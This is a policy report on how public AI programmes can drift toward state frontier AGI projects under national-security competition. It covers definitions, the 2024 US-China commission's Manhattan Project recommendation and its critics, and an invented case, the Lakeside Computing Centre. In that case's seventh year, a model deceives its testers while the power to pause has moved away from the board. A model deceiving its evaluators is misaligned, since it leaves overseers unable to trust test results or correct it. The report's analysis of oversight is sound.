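# From Public AI to Government AGI Projects: Mission Drift Under National-Security Competition

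## What do "public AI" and "a state frontier project" mean?

Public AI is AI infrastructure, data or models that a public body funds, provides and governs for general benefit. Its supporters want people outside a few large companies to be able to use advanced AI and have some say over it. A state frontier project is a programme that a government runs or directs to build the most capable AI, usually for national-security reasons. The two have different aims and mostly different supporters, but both need data centres, chips, engineers and a legislature willing to pay. A government that has gathered these for public AI therefore already has much of what it would need for a state frontier project. Mission drift is a change in what a programme is for, whom it serves or who controls it, away from the purpose its founders or defenders gave for it.

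The Public AI Network (2024), a group that promotes public AI, traces the phrase "public AI" to a June 2023 article by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders in *Foreign Policy*. Several definitions have appeared since, and they disagree on points that matter for mission drift.

### The AI stack

Engineers picture an AI system as a stack of layers, each resting on the one below. Sitaraman and Pascal, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, count four. (Their paper came out in 2024 from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, and "the Vanderbilt definition" below is theirs.)

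| Layer | What it consists of | What a government could own or run |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Specialised chips, mostly graphics processors, and the equipment that makes them | Chips for its own machines; in principle, a factory |
| Cloud | Data centres that join thousands of chips into usable computing power | Supercomputers and public data centres |
| Data and models | The text, images and recordings from which a model learns, and the model that results | Public datasets; a model that public staff train |
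| Applications | The products through which people use a model | A tax-help assistant, a tool for hospitals |

The bottom two layers make up compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Public ownership costs the most at these layers. One or a few firms supply the hardware, and few companies can pay for a large data centre. *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025) cites the cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI built in 2024, which began with 100,000 Nvidia chips, doubled in size by the end of the year and cost an estimated several billion dollars. A dataset, by contrast, can be fully public without a large computer.

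Much public AI is public in some layers and private in others. OLMo, a model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, has open code and training data, but the institute trained it on Google's machines. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center, a public institution, trained its Spanish-language model Alia on its own supercomputer. Sieker and colleagues place Alia at the top of a six-step scale of "publicness" and OLMo one step below.

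Sitaraman and Pascal want the US government to build data centres, run a public cloud and organise public data for training. They also think it is critical that the government hire technical staff, who could build systems and judge what contractors are selling.

### Three definitions of public AI

*An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) defines public AI in the sense closest to ordinary usage, as AI models that the public can use and that governments or other public bodies fund, provide and govern. It could be a public service for language models, a national AI agency modelled on a national health service, or a set of library-like organisations where people could try many models and get help with them. Vincent and colleagues see regulation as separate from public AI but complementary to it, partly because officials who have built a model will be better at regulating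 the companies that build them.

Mozilla's *Public AI*, a 2024 paper from the foundation behind the Firefox browser, describes an ecosystem of initiatives rather than a kind of institution. These promote "public goods" (open, shared resources), "public orientation" (starting from people the market serves badly) and "public use" (applications that companies neglect or ought not to build). The paper gives government no special role. Nik Marda, who co-wrote it, told Tech Brew (2024) that there was no reason to act as if a single stakeholder could shape public AI. Sieker and colleagues point out that Mozilla lists too much dependence on governments and their money as a risk.

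The Vanderbilt definition has two parts. The government funds, owns and runs layers of the AI stack alongside private ones, and it regulates private AI firms like public utilities. American law once barred railways from owning the companies whose coal they carried, and Sitaraman and Pascal would separate chip makers, cloud providers and model developers in the same way. They would also require these firms to serve all customers on equal terms, and would restrict foreign ownership.

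The Mozilla and Vanderbilt papers came out together on 30 September 2024, ahead of a joint workshop in Washington. In the announcement, the Economic Security Project's *New Research Offers Blueprint to Build Public AI* (2024), the coalition was already offering two quite different reasons for public AI. Marda spoke of useful applications that nobody builds at scale because they make no profit, while Sitaraman warned that a government's dependence on a few powerful firms endangers national security.

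The sharpest disagreement is over access. Under Vincent and colleagues' definition, a model that the public cannot use is not public AI. Sitaraman and Pascal allow for a public option that serves only the government, reasoning that officials could then do work in-house when the market's offers were poor. Authors also differ on who counts as public. Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir, in *Policy 101*, quote the Vanderbilt wording but add nonprofit organisations as builders, and the Public AI Network requires ultimate public control but not state ownership. Below, "public AI" keeps the core of Vincent and colleagues' definition and does not include utility-style regulation.

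An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, is not automatically public AI. In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) argue that the weights do nothing until someone pays for chips to run them and engineers to adapt them, and that a company can stop releasing new ones whenever it likes. The most popular open models came from companies. In late May 2025, Meta's Llama 3.1-8B had about 6 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, compared with 29,000 for OLMo 2-7B.

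Tan and colleagues ask for public funding, access and governance, plus commitments from private firms. But their list of ways countries already pursue AI in the public interest includes "state-corporate fusion", meaning close government control over private companies, with China's AI programmes as an example. A definition of public AI based on that list would include state-directed AI from the start.

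### Public options and counterweights

A public option is a publicly provided service that exists alongside private ones and that people may choose to use. Alstott and Sitaraman's *Introduction*, an opening chapter on the subject, gives public schools and public swimming pools as examples. The Roosevelt Institute's *The Public Options Tool Kit* (2026) repeats a condition from Alstott and Sitaraman's earlier book that the service should come at a reasonable cost.

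Many supporters of public AI hope that it will act as a counterweight, with a public body limiting private labs' power by offering an alternative, testing their claims or bargaining with them. Economists disagree about whether an alternative has this effect even in ordinary markets. Kang (2023), in *The Public Option and Optimal Redistribution*, contrasts the claim that public options push private providers to offer better service at lower cost with critics' reply that they may raise private prices.

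A public AI model also has to be good enough to compete with private ones. Vincent and colleagues call failure to do so perhaps the biggest risk, since it may make the model irrelevant. Testing and bargaining probably don't require as good a model. An agency with competent staff and enough access can check a company's safety claims without owning a better model than the company's.

### State frontier projects and AGI

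A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far, so which models qualify changes with every major release. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI as good as or better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) refers to AI that matches or exceeds human capabilities in every cognitive area. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* cautions that its bar is much higher than what some people mean by the term. A government that promised to reach AGI first could declare success or keep going, depending on which definition it chose.

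Hastings-Woodhouse examines the most concentrated form of state frontier project, in which the US government brings AGI development into one project under its direct control. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" of this sort in 2024. Looser arrangements also count, because a state frontier project must direct the work but need not own a laboratory. In *Situational Awareness*, part IV, *The Project* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner described an arrangement in which the government is in charge, the leading labs merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his) and Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power.

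Governments could also act together. Forethought considers a project that several countries sponsor and oversee, and compares it with a US-only project, a UN-led one and regulated private enterprise. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* lists the European physics laboratory CERN and the satellite organisation Intelsat as proposed models, alongside the Manhattan Project.

Reasons, ambition and legal powers do not work well for telling public AI programmes and state frontier projects apart. Tech Policy Press' *Charting a New Course* contains a civic argument that democratic governments should develop AGI themselves because such an unpredictable technology needs ethical oversight, and the models it offers include the Manhattan Project. Sieker and colleagues write about public AI, not security, but they want at least one fully open-source model with capabilities close to those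 of the best proprietary ones.

Writers on both public AI and state frontier projects have pointed to the Defense Production Act, which lets the US executive compel companies to accept contracts that national defence requires. Joel Dodge, whose paper appeared alongside Mozilla's and Vanderbilt's, argues that the government could use it to acquire chips for a public cloud. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that it might let the executive take so much computing power that no private lab could train a frontier model, though its feasibility is disputed.

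### Three things people call drift

People use "drift" for three different events, and evidence of one is not evidence of the others.

An institution can keep its name, its building and most of its staff while changing what it does and whom it serves. Statutes, contracts and access rules record this kind of change.

An institution's justification can change while the institution itself stays the same. For example, its defenders may stop citing scientific research in speeches and budget requests and start citing national security. This may be harmless, because a research programme can win votes with talk of foreign rivals and still serve researchers. But it may also lead to a change of purpose, since legislators who funded the programme for security will eventually expect it to provide security.

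Finally, a security programme can take the money and political support that a civic one would have received. The civic institution may continue unchanged, or may never be created. This diversion is the hardest of the three to establish, because it rests on a claim about what a legislature would otherwise have done.

### A seven-part test

The seven questions below are this report's own test for a change of purpose. Each comes with the answer for an invented case, the Lakeside Computing Centre, which a national legislature sets up at a public university.

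1. Legal purpose: what does the founding law tell the institution to do? Lakeside's statute names research and teaching for the general benefit.
2. Controlling agency: who appoints the director and approves the budget? At Lakeside a board does, with half its members from the university and half from the legislature's nominees.
3. Users: who may use it? Any researcher, nonprofit or small business in the country may apply.
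4. Openness: what does it publish, and what does it classify? Lakeside publishes its models, its code and a log of who used the machines. It classifies nothing.
5. Capability sought: how powerful a system is it trying to build? Lakeside wants models good enough for its users' projects, such as spotting crop disease.
6. Measure of success: what does the annual report count? It counts users served and the cost of serving them.
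7. Power to stop: who can halt the work? The board can by majority vote, and the legislature can by withholding money.

In its second year, Lakeside needs a bigger budget, and the director tells legislators that the centre will keep the country ahead of its rivals. This changes the justification but none of the seven answers.

In the third year the defence department pays to double the number of chips and reserves 40 per cent of the machine time for its contractors. This changes the list of users, but the civilian users still get a fifth more time than before, since they have 60 per cent of a machine twice the size.

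In the fourth year, the department classifies the work on its share. Lakeside stops publishing its full log, and staff without a security clearance can no longer enter one wing. The other six questions also become harder for outsiders to answer.

Then a rival country unveils a strong new model. In one vote, the legislature changes Lakeside's legal purpose and controlling agency by adding national security to its statute and giving the defence department a majority on the board. In the sixth year, the new board suspends open applications and commits every chip to a single training run meant to produce a model better than any in existence. In the annual report, the board now measures progress by how many months Lakeside is ahead of the rival.

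In the seventh year, an engineer sees the model deceiving its testers and asks for a pause. The university's board members lack the clearance to hear why, and the power to halt the run has passed to the head of the defence department. A classified project could have stronger checks than this. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that technical staff as well as leaders be able to trigger an emergency pause, and that Congress give an expert board binding authority over new training runs. Elections alone are a slow check, and the Roosevelt Institute warns that a corrupt administration can abuse its power over public options between elections.

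No set number of changed answers marks the exact moment of drift, and some changes matter more than others. A reserved share of machine time ends when the contract does, while a new statute, a new controlling agency or the loss of the power to stop is much harder to reverse. Drift also depends on the starting point. A centre whose founding law already named national security might look just like Lakeside in its seventh year without having drifted.

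By then Lakeside is no longer public AI as Vincent and colleagues define it, because the public cannot use it. The first half of the Vanderbilt definition still fits, because the government funds, owns and runs the machines, private labs still operate alongside it, and a public option may serve the government alone. Sitaraman and Pascal could reasonably object, since they expect public AI to face scrutiny from Congress, the courts and the media, and a classified training run gives the media in particular very little to examine.

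This test would not detect diversion. Suppose that in the fifth year the legislature had left Lakeside as it was, but had cancelled the second building it had planned there and spent the money on a secret site elsewhere. All seven answers for Lakeside would stay the same. To establish diversion, an investigator would have to compare the two budgets and then show that the second building would otherwise have gone ahead.

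## Who called for a Manhattan Project for AI, and what followed?

In June 2024, a forecast of a Manhattan Project for AI reached Washington, and in November advisers formally recommended one to Congress. Neither the forecaster nor the advisers came from the movement for public AI.

### A forecast for 2027 or 2028

Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

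He expected AI systems to take over AI research once they matched human researchers, and then to improve so quickly that they far surpassed people. At that point, a lead of a few months might decide a war. He thought that once officials understood this, they would not leave the work to a San Francisco start-up, which he compared to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

He also thought the companies would need the government because they could not protect their models from Chinese spies. He did not want a chief executive to hold something like the power to launch nuclear weapons, and he wanted the state to manage the severe safety problems he expected during the months of fastest progress.

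Aschenbrenner did not expect the government to literally nationalise the labs. He thought they might come to work with the defence department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, while a few hundred core researchers moved to a secure site. He said his main claim was a prediction, not a recommendation, and he regretted the need for government involvement. But he also gave reasons why only the state could do the job, which is hard to distinguish from arguing that it should. As of December 2026, the period in which he expected this to happen has not begun, and the leading American labs are still separate companies.

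### What the commission asked for

The advice to Congress came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC). In *The China Commission's Report*, a ChinaTalk podcast interview, commission member Michael Kuiken explained that Congress set up the USCC in 2000, around the time it was opening up trade with China, to monitor the results. The commission holds hearings, writes a long annual report and recommends laws, but it cannot fund programmes, give orders to agencies or force a vote in Congress.

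Party leaders in the House and Senate choose the commission's members, who mostly come from politics, defence and trade. According to USCC's *Commission Members*, Kuiken spent nearly 23 years in the Senate, Randall Schriver was an assistant secretary of defense, and Leland Miller runs a company that surveys the Chinese economy. By 2026 Kuiken also sat on an advisory council at Anthropic, one of the leading AI labs. *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*, from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the commission as generally hardline on China.

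The USCC submitted its *2024 Report to Congress* on 19 November 2024, after all twelve members voted for it. The commission marked ten of its 32 recommendations as the most important. The first was that Congress create and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only equalled people in every domain would meet the first standard but not the second, so it would be unclear when a programme using this definition had finished. The online version, USCC's *Recommendations*, has "usurp" instead of "surpass".

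The commission asked Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with money for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress votes most agency budgets a year at a time, and a company is more likely to build a data centre if its contract doesn't depend on next year's vote.

Congress would also direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX rating" to items in the AI industry. DX is the higher of two ratings in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of rules about whose order a supplier must fill first. If a factory has promised 10,000 chips to a video-streaming company, then receives a DX order for 10,000 more and can't make both batches on time, the streaming company must wait. So must any defence customer with the lower rating.

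Both measures would steer public money and scarce parts towards private companies. The commissioners did not ask for a government laboratory or say who would own the resulting system. On the seven-part test, they specified the purpose (a race), the capability sought (AGI) and the measure of success (American leadership). The only official they named was the defence secretary, but they did not specify which agency would control the programme, who would use the system, how open it would be or who would have the power to stop it.

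The commission's recommendation does not mention safety or require anyone to test the system or keep it under control. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, had given safety as one of his reasons for putting the government in charge.

### The evidence about China

Jacob Helberg, another of the twelve commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The same day, critics objected that the commission had not shown this. The full 793-page report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages that recommended building it. China's cabinet published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, but its target for 2030 was an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, an ordinary aim for industrial growth.

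The critics also found basic mistakes, such as references to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3" and a description of OpenAI as a model. They recalled the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. Later intelligence put the Soviet total of intercontinental missiles at four.

Helberg did not answer a journalist's request for comment. The commission may have had evidence it could not publish, because its members receive classified briefings and put part of what they learn in a classified annex. In the ChinaTalk interview, Miller called the annual report "evidence-based" and said that staff often tell commissioners when the evidence will not support a claim, but he was speaking about the commission's work in general rather than answering the charge about AGI.

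A commissioner who misnames a chatbot may still be right that AGI would matter a great deal. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which showed that China was not far behind. This made the American lead look less safe, but one company's strong model is not evidence of a state programme to reach AGI.

A year later the commission was more open about a similar gap in its evidence. The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) called for a national push on quantum computing and said that the commission "presumes that China is actively racing" and that China is probably hiding its most advanced work. The 2024 AGI recommendation contains no such acknowledgment. On the published record, the critics were right that the commission called for a race without showing that China was running one. The critics did not prove that China was not racing,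 but their criticism did not depend on proving it.

### Manhattan, Apollo or neither

In February 2025 Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" while visiting Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which began as a Manhattan Project site. His remark did not commit any funding, but it showed that the comparison had spread from an advisory commission to the cabinet. Late that year his department started the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to science, energy and national security.

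Some people who wanted a national AGI programme thought the Manhattan Project was the wrong model. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed the Apollo Moon programme instead. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat who works at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and Craig Martell was the defence department's first chief digital and AI officer. By their figures, each programme cost about 0.4 per cent of US national income a year, or $100 billion today, so they were not asking for a smaller effort. The military ran the Manhattan Project in secret to make one weapon, whereas Apollo was a public, civilian programme that paid for scholarships and produced guidance and propulsion technology with both civilian and military uses.

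Much of Chessen and Martell's case is about trust. By their count, nuclear power has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years, yet the public turned against it, partly because people associated it with the bomb. They expect a secret military AGI project to turn the public against AI in the same way.

They also doubt that AGI would be a "wonder weapon" that gives the first country to build it a decisive advantage. They expect the country that uses it most widely to gain the most, as with earlier general-purpose technologies. A construction race might even favour China, which planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was expanding its electricity generation five times as fast as the United States.

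Their programme would therefore teach people to use AI and send advisers to small businesses, as agricultural extension offices do for farmers. It would build a national data store and shared infrastructure for particular industries. It would also fund safety research, pay for technical approaches that companies neglect, and expand nuclear power. American diplomats would try to prevent a militarised race with China.

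| | Aschenbrenner's forecast | The commission's recommendation | The Apollo model of Chessen and Martell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Superhuman AI ahead of rivals | AGI ahead of rivals | AGI and its wide use across society |
| Who is in charge | The national-security side of government | Not stated | A civilian federal programme |
| Who does the work | The leading labs, after a more or less voluntary merger | Private companies under contract | Federal and state governments, companies and civil society |
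| Openness | Secret | Not stated | Public, with protection for costly models |
| Safety | A reason for state control | Not mentioned | A research programme |

Several of these plans overlap with public AI. A shared data store would count as public AI if a public body governed it and people could use it. But Chessen and Martell want these things because they would help the United States lead, and they say little about who would govern them.

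Apollo is also an odd example to follow for avoiding a race, since its purpose was to reach the Moon before the Soviet Union did. The plan's aim of spreading AI widely is in tension with its aim of guarding the most expensive models, which Chessen and Martell call "critical national assets". The more valuable a model becomes, the stronger the argument for restricting access to it, so a programme could begin like Apollo and become more like the Manhattan Project as its models improved.

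In September 2026, Rebecca Gibbons raised a broader objection in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026). She thinks the comparison of AI to nuclear weapons has prevailed over dozens of other analogies in policy debate, and she cites the commission's recommendation and Wright's remark as examples. She argues that three parts of the analogy need more scrutiny: who has the authority to act, how safety works in the two fields, and the Manhattan Project framing itself.

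She finds the analogy partly useful on the question of authority. The US president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of a frontier AI company can likewise decide to release a model that may eventually harm millions of people. In both cases, the public has reason to worry about one person holding so much power. But nuclear missiles can kill huge numbers of people within half an hour, while a released model causes harm later, as people misuse it on a large scale. Nothing in the nuclear world resembles the release of a powerful tool that anyone can use and improve.

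Gibbons wants the US government to have time to deal with these dangers, which is nearly the opposite of what the commission wanted. Her comparison also raises a problem for a state frontier project, which might take the decision to release a model away from a company's chief executive but would give it to a government in which one person already controls the launch of nuclear weapons. Members of Congress have proposed bills to limit the president's power to use those weapons first.

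### What became of the recommendation

In 2025, a single federal body for economic statecraft replaced the AGI programme as the commission's first priority, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The body would bring together the offices that handle export controls and sanctions. The commission also wanted the government to stop sales of AI chips above a certain power to customers in rival countries and instead let them rent access through the cloud, with identity checks.

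The commission now described quantum computing much as it had described AGI in 2024. It proposed a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030 and warned that coming second might do irreversible harm. It also asked for fellowships, laboratories and a software institute that would coordinate open-source work, using the National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes, a federal research programme, as one of its models. It was thus using a race with China to argue for fairly open institutions, which it had not done for AGI.

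Recommendation 8 on the 2025 list is classified. The public knows only that it concerns competition with China in advanced technology. It may have nothing to do with AGI, but people without a clearance cannot rule out that the commission moved the Manhattan Project idea into it.

By March 2026 a commission working group was concentrating on how China uses AI in its factories, though USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) repeated the 2024 definition of AGI. Open models need less computing power to deploy, and the factories that use them produce data that Chinese industry can learn from. The working group warned that even successful limits on the chips China uses for training might not stop it from gaining an advantage this way. If so, a crash programme to reach AGI first would miss a large part of the competition, as Chessen and Martell had argued.

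The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) came out on 18 November, with a chapter on China's attempt to control the AI stack from chips to models. In its summary of the 30 recommendations, Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the broadcaster mentioned no AGI programme. It did report these proposals on AI:

- Chinese open-weight models would need independent security tests and time-limited permits for certain uses, such as critical infrastructure.
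- Companies that export advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sales did not use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needed.
- A national data initiative would coordinate how federal agencies manage their data.

The commission's data initiative comes closest to public AI, since Sitaraman and Pascal also want the government to organise public data. But they want the data for training models, and Radio Free Asia does not report that the commission's initiative has that purpose.

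The commission had moved from asking the government to pay for AGI to asking it to control chips, data and Chinese models. Turnover may explain part of the change. Only five of the twelve members who approved the 2024 report were still on the commission in 2026, and Helberg was not one of them.

There is also no public sign that Congress funded the programme. The AI money that moved through Congress was for more ordinary purposes. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lennett, 2026) describes spending bills in which the House largely rejected the Trump administration's proposed cuts to science. The House maintained or increased the budgets of bodies such as the National Science Foundation, with explicit support for AI research, technical standards and shared research infrastructure. Such shared infrastructure is much closer to public AI than to a race for AGI.

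Advisers kept asking for a larger federal role but did not agree on what it should be. In June 2026, a commission of the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy institute, called in *US Leadership in the Age of AI* (2026) for a new kind of partnership between government and business. In October, Zoë Baird wrote in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026) that Congress and the president were far from consensus on the government's role. She wanted Congress to appoint a new commission on AI, citing the one that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a precedent. She also reported that the heads of the main AI developers were calling for a slowdown and for regulation, whereas two years earlier the USCC had wanted to give companies like theirs public money to go faster.

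### Separate origins

None of the works described here argued for public AI. Aschenbrenner mentioned one form of it, a public cloud with a few hundred million dollars' worth of computing for academics, in order to reject it. He grouped it with licensing and safety standards as well-meant proposals that made a category error, because he thought the technology could decide wars. The commission's AGI recommendation offers the public no access to a model, a dataset or a data centre. Chessen and Martell came closest to arguing for public AI, but they wrote five months after the commission, in reply to it.

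The dates also suggest that the proposals for public AI and for a Manhattan Project began separately. Schneier and Sanders wrote about public AI in June 2023, a year before Aschenbrenner's forecast, and their worry was corporate control. Sitaraman and Pascal did connect public AI with national security, and their paper came out seven weeks before the commission's report. But the commission stopped updating that report on 11 October 2024, only eleven days after their paper appeared. Sitaraman and Pascal hoped to make the government less dependent on a few powerful firms, whereas the commission proposed to give leading firms long contracts and priority access to scarce parts.

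The call for a Manhattan Project was a response to rivalry with China and proposed a state frontier project from the start, so it was not a public AI proposal that had drifted. Any shift from public AI to such a project would have to come later and by another route. Supporters of public AI might adopt the security argument to win votes, or a legislature might give a security agency control of machines it had bought for researchers.

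## How can an argument for public AI become one for a state frontier project?

Sitaraman and Pascal defend public AI on national-security grounds without asking the government to race to AGI, so their paper is a good place to look for where one proposal turns into the other. They were answering Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had written in the *Washington Post* in July 2024 that either the United States and its allies would shape AI or authoritarian states would. People in Washington often concluded from warnings like his that the government should leave the leading companies alone so they could beat China. Sitaraman and Pascal agree that AI matters to national security and that the United States should stay at the cutting edge, but they think relying on a handful of lightly regulated companies would make the country less safe.

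### Four security arguments for public AI

Their longest argument is about innovation and independence. They cite the economist Mariana Mazzucato's work on inventions from federal programmes, and they expect dominant firms to hold back rivals. They also worry about what a supplier can do to a government that has no alternative. Elon Musk, who controls the Starlink satellite network, acknowledged withholding its service to thwart a Ukrainian attack. A public AI stack would give American officials an alternative if an AI company did something similar.

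Sitaraman and Pascal also argue that markets neglect public goods. Companies have spent billions of dollars on choosing which videos and advertisements to show people, and far less on improving veterans' benefits. Public developers could work on hunger, disease or climate change without having to earn a return. Sitaraman and Pascal count national security among these neglected goods, and they cite delays and cost overruns in defence contracting as a reason to do more of the work in-house.

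Sitaraman and Pascal argue for safe and democratic AI partly because it would help America's reputation. Other countries are comparing the United States with China, and AI that protected privacy and civil rights would make the American example more attractive. Sitaraman and Pascal think it naive to expect such AI from Silicon Valley, given its record on children's safety, personal data and election interference.

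The remaining argument, about high-risk activities, is that private firms do too little AI safety research because everyone shares the benefits. On this argument, the government should do the research itself, with its own computers and models.

The arguments from independence, public goods and democratic values are compatible with a service that has many users, but the argument from high-risk activities is harder to reconcile with one.

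### The step at which broad access drops out

Put as a list of premises, Sitaraman and Pascal's reasoning about high-risk AI runs roughly like this:

1. Future AI models may cause catastrophes, and perhaps threaten human survival.
2. Private firms do too little safety research.
3. The government should therefore be at the cutting edge of safety research.
4. To get there, it needs AI capabilities of its own, with which public employees and independent nonprofit researchers can build and test frontier models.
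5. If a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) does appear, the first people to deal with it should be public developers and national security professionals, whom the public can hold to account.
6. They would most likely do so in a closed, classified facility, which could help to contain the system.

Broad access ends at step 5. Before that, a nonprofit researcher without a security clearance can still use the machines. Step 5 includes only people who work for the state, and the classified facility in step 6 gives them a legal reason to keep everyone else out.

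Sitaraman and Pascal make this argument conditionally. They call existential risk "remote but non-negligible", and nothing in their argument would require closing the rest of the public AI system, so a public cloud for hospitals could keep running at a separate site.

But step 5 also depends on an unstated condition. For public employees to encounter a superintelligence first, the government must either build the most capable system itself or get access to a company's system very early. Building it would be a state frontier project. A public option only has to be good enough to be useful, but a laboratory with this goal has to stay ahead of every other developer. Early access to companies' models would avoid the need for such a project, but corporate engineers would then encounter the system before public employees did.

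They give two more reasons for preferring the government here. Companies have an incentive to release models without enough testing, and the state has decades of experience guarding nuclear weapons, disease samples and secrets. Both are reasons to control something dangerous and have little to do with serving users.

Elsewhere in the paper, Sitaraman and Pascal also draw on military examples. They list the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme, the internet and the Covid vaccine programme as evidence that the US government can innovate. They also count a Defense Department platform for building military AI models among the country's early efforts at public AI, though it would fail Vincent and colleagues' definition because the public cannot use it.

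Others have taken a similar step from distrust of companies to a state-led project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) starts from the complaint that a private company has no legitimate authority to make decisions that could affect all of humanity. It then considers a frontier partnership between governments and companies, led by the United States and including its allies. It also raises the objection that a national project would concentrate power and that someone could use it to undermine democracy. Sitaraman and Pascal acknowledge past government abuses but don't ask whether a classified facility would make new ones easier.

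### The safeguards, and a critic from the computing industry

Sitaraman and Pascal want strict privacy rules and independent oversight of public AI because the US government has spied on civil rights leaders and collected data in bulk. They also want public stacks to exist alongside private ones.

These safeguards mostly address other dangers. Privacy rules protect people whose data the government holds, and private alternatives protect customers who would rather use another provider, but neither keeps a public machine open to outside users. Independent overseers might keep it open if they had security clearances and could veto a change in who uses the machine, but Sitaraman and Pascal do not describe the overseers' powers.

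Glenn Lockwood's *A critique of the call for public AI* attacks Sitaraman and Pascal's paper almost line by line. Lockwood works in the AI infrastructure business and used to work on government supercomputers, though he describes himself as neither an AI expert nor a policy specialist. His main complaint is that the "more affordable mission-driven staff" they hope for do not exist in AI. He argues that to compete with industry, the government would have to pay some researchers more than the president earns, and would still need to offer a clear mission and a workplace that suits ambitious people.

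He also thinks the paper gives too little credit to partnerships that already work. The Energy Department and the National Science Foundation have provided national supercomputers for decades, with contractors running the laboratories and companies such as IBM building the machines. Much of the software for training AI is open source, and the government is free to help develop it.

Lockwood calls matching the largest AI companies "not tractable, full stop". He would like to see a leading government supercomputer train a trillion-parameter model to completion, instead of running it for a few steps and publishing a paper. He also asks what would happen to a public data centre when Congress fails to pass a budget, since idle chips lose a great deal of money.

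Lockwood replies to the point about classified facilities that no frontier lab is open anyway. He believes the labs guard their sites at least as carefully as the government does its classified data centres, because they fear the same spies. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, had called the labs' security abysmal. Lockwood also says that nobody he knows in the industry plans to release a superintelligence as soon as it works, because it would cost too much to run.

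Later events partly support his view on release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities. The company gave it to selected technology firms and organisations responsible for critical software instead of releasing it to the public, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. This weakens the claim that commercial incentives always lead to hasty release, though other companies may not be as cautious.

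If Lockwood is right about pay and cost, a government is unlikely to get from a public option to the frontier by enlarging its own laboratory. It could still get there by using other people's laboratories, as Aschenbrenner forecast, because Lockwood's critique doesn't apply to that route.

### Public AI without a security argument

Most proposals for public AI start from concerns other than national security. Vincent and colleagues point out that AI models learn from an internet and a culture that the public created, and they want public money for AI research to produce public benefits instead of private profits. Tan and colleagues think of AI as public infrastructure, like highways or libraries. Neither argument justifies giving security officials priority.

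In August 2026, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) made a more radical proposal, again without appealing to national security. If investors gave up on the two companies, the government would turn their research into national laboratories supervised by Congress. Local or regional utilities would run the data centres, much as they run water and electricity. Schneier and Sanders reject AGI as a goal, calling it "fanciful" and "anti-social", and would limit training runs according to their cost and public benefit.

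Their plan would nevertheless give the government two of the world's leading frontier labs. This would partly answer Lockwood's objection about hiring, because the labs already employ the experts, although many might leave once their pay fell to civil-service levels. A later administration that wanted a state frontier project could change the labs' goal instead of building new ones. So a purely civic argument can produce an institution that is easy to redirect, whereas a small public cloud might not be worth redirecting even if it was justified on security grounds.

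Writers can also combine the civic and military cases in a single sentence, as Ackerman (2026) does in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* when he objects to leaving AI in the hands of oligarchs and calls it a "weapon of mass destruction".

A public institution's mission can drift even if nobody makes a new argument for changing it. This could happen in at least five ways, each of which would leave different evidence in the records.

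### Budgets are easier to win on security grounds

The director of a public computing centre competes for money with schools, hospitals and roads. Helping researchers is one of hundreds of good causes, but pointing to a foreign rival's progress makes delay look dangerous. A director who wins money this way will have to report on the rival the following year, and legislators may then attach conditions to the funding.

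The Trump administration's budget request for 2027 shows why a director might be tempted. It would cut the National Science Foundation's budget by nearly 55 per cent, to $4 billion. The foundation's funding for basic AI research would fall by 32 per cent, while the defence and energy departments would get more money for applied AI research, according to Scientific American.

Congress decides the final figures, however. FABBS, a federation of behavioural-science societies, reports in *President’s FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again* (2026) that Congress turned down most of the cuts requested for 2026, leaving many science agencies with roughly flat funding. The recent American evidence therefore supports only the narrower claim that security arguments appeal to this administration, because civic science can still win votes in Congress.

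The pull toward a state frontier project may be stronger in countries without large technology companies. Chatham House (2026), a British foreign-policy institute, suggests that high defence spending and a boom in dual-use (civilian and military) AI could help smaller powers catch up. For a government in that position, the defence budget may be the only one large enough to pay for such a project.

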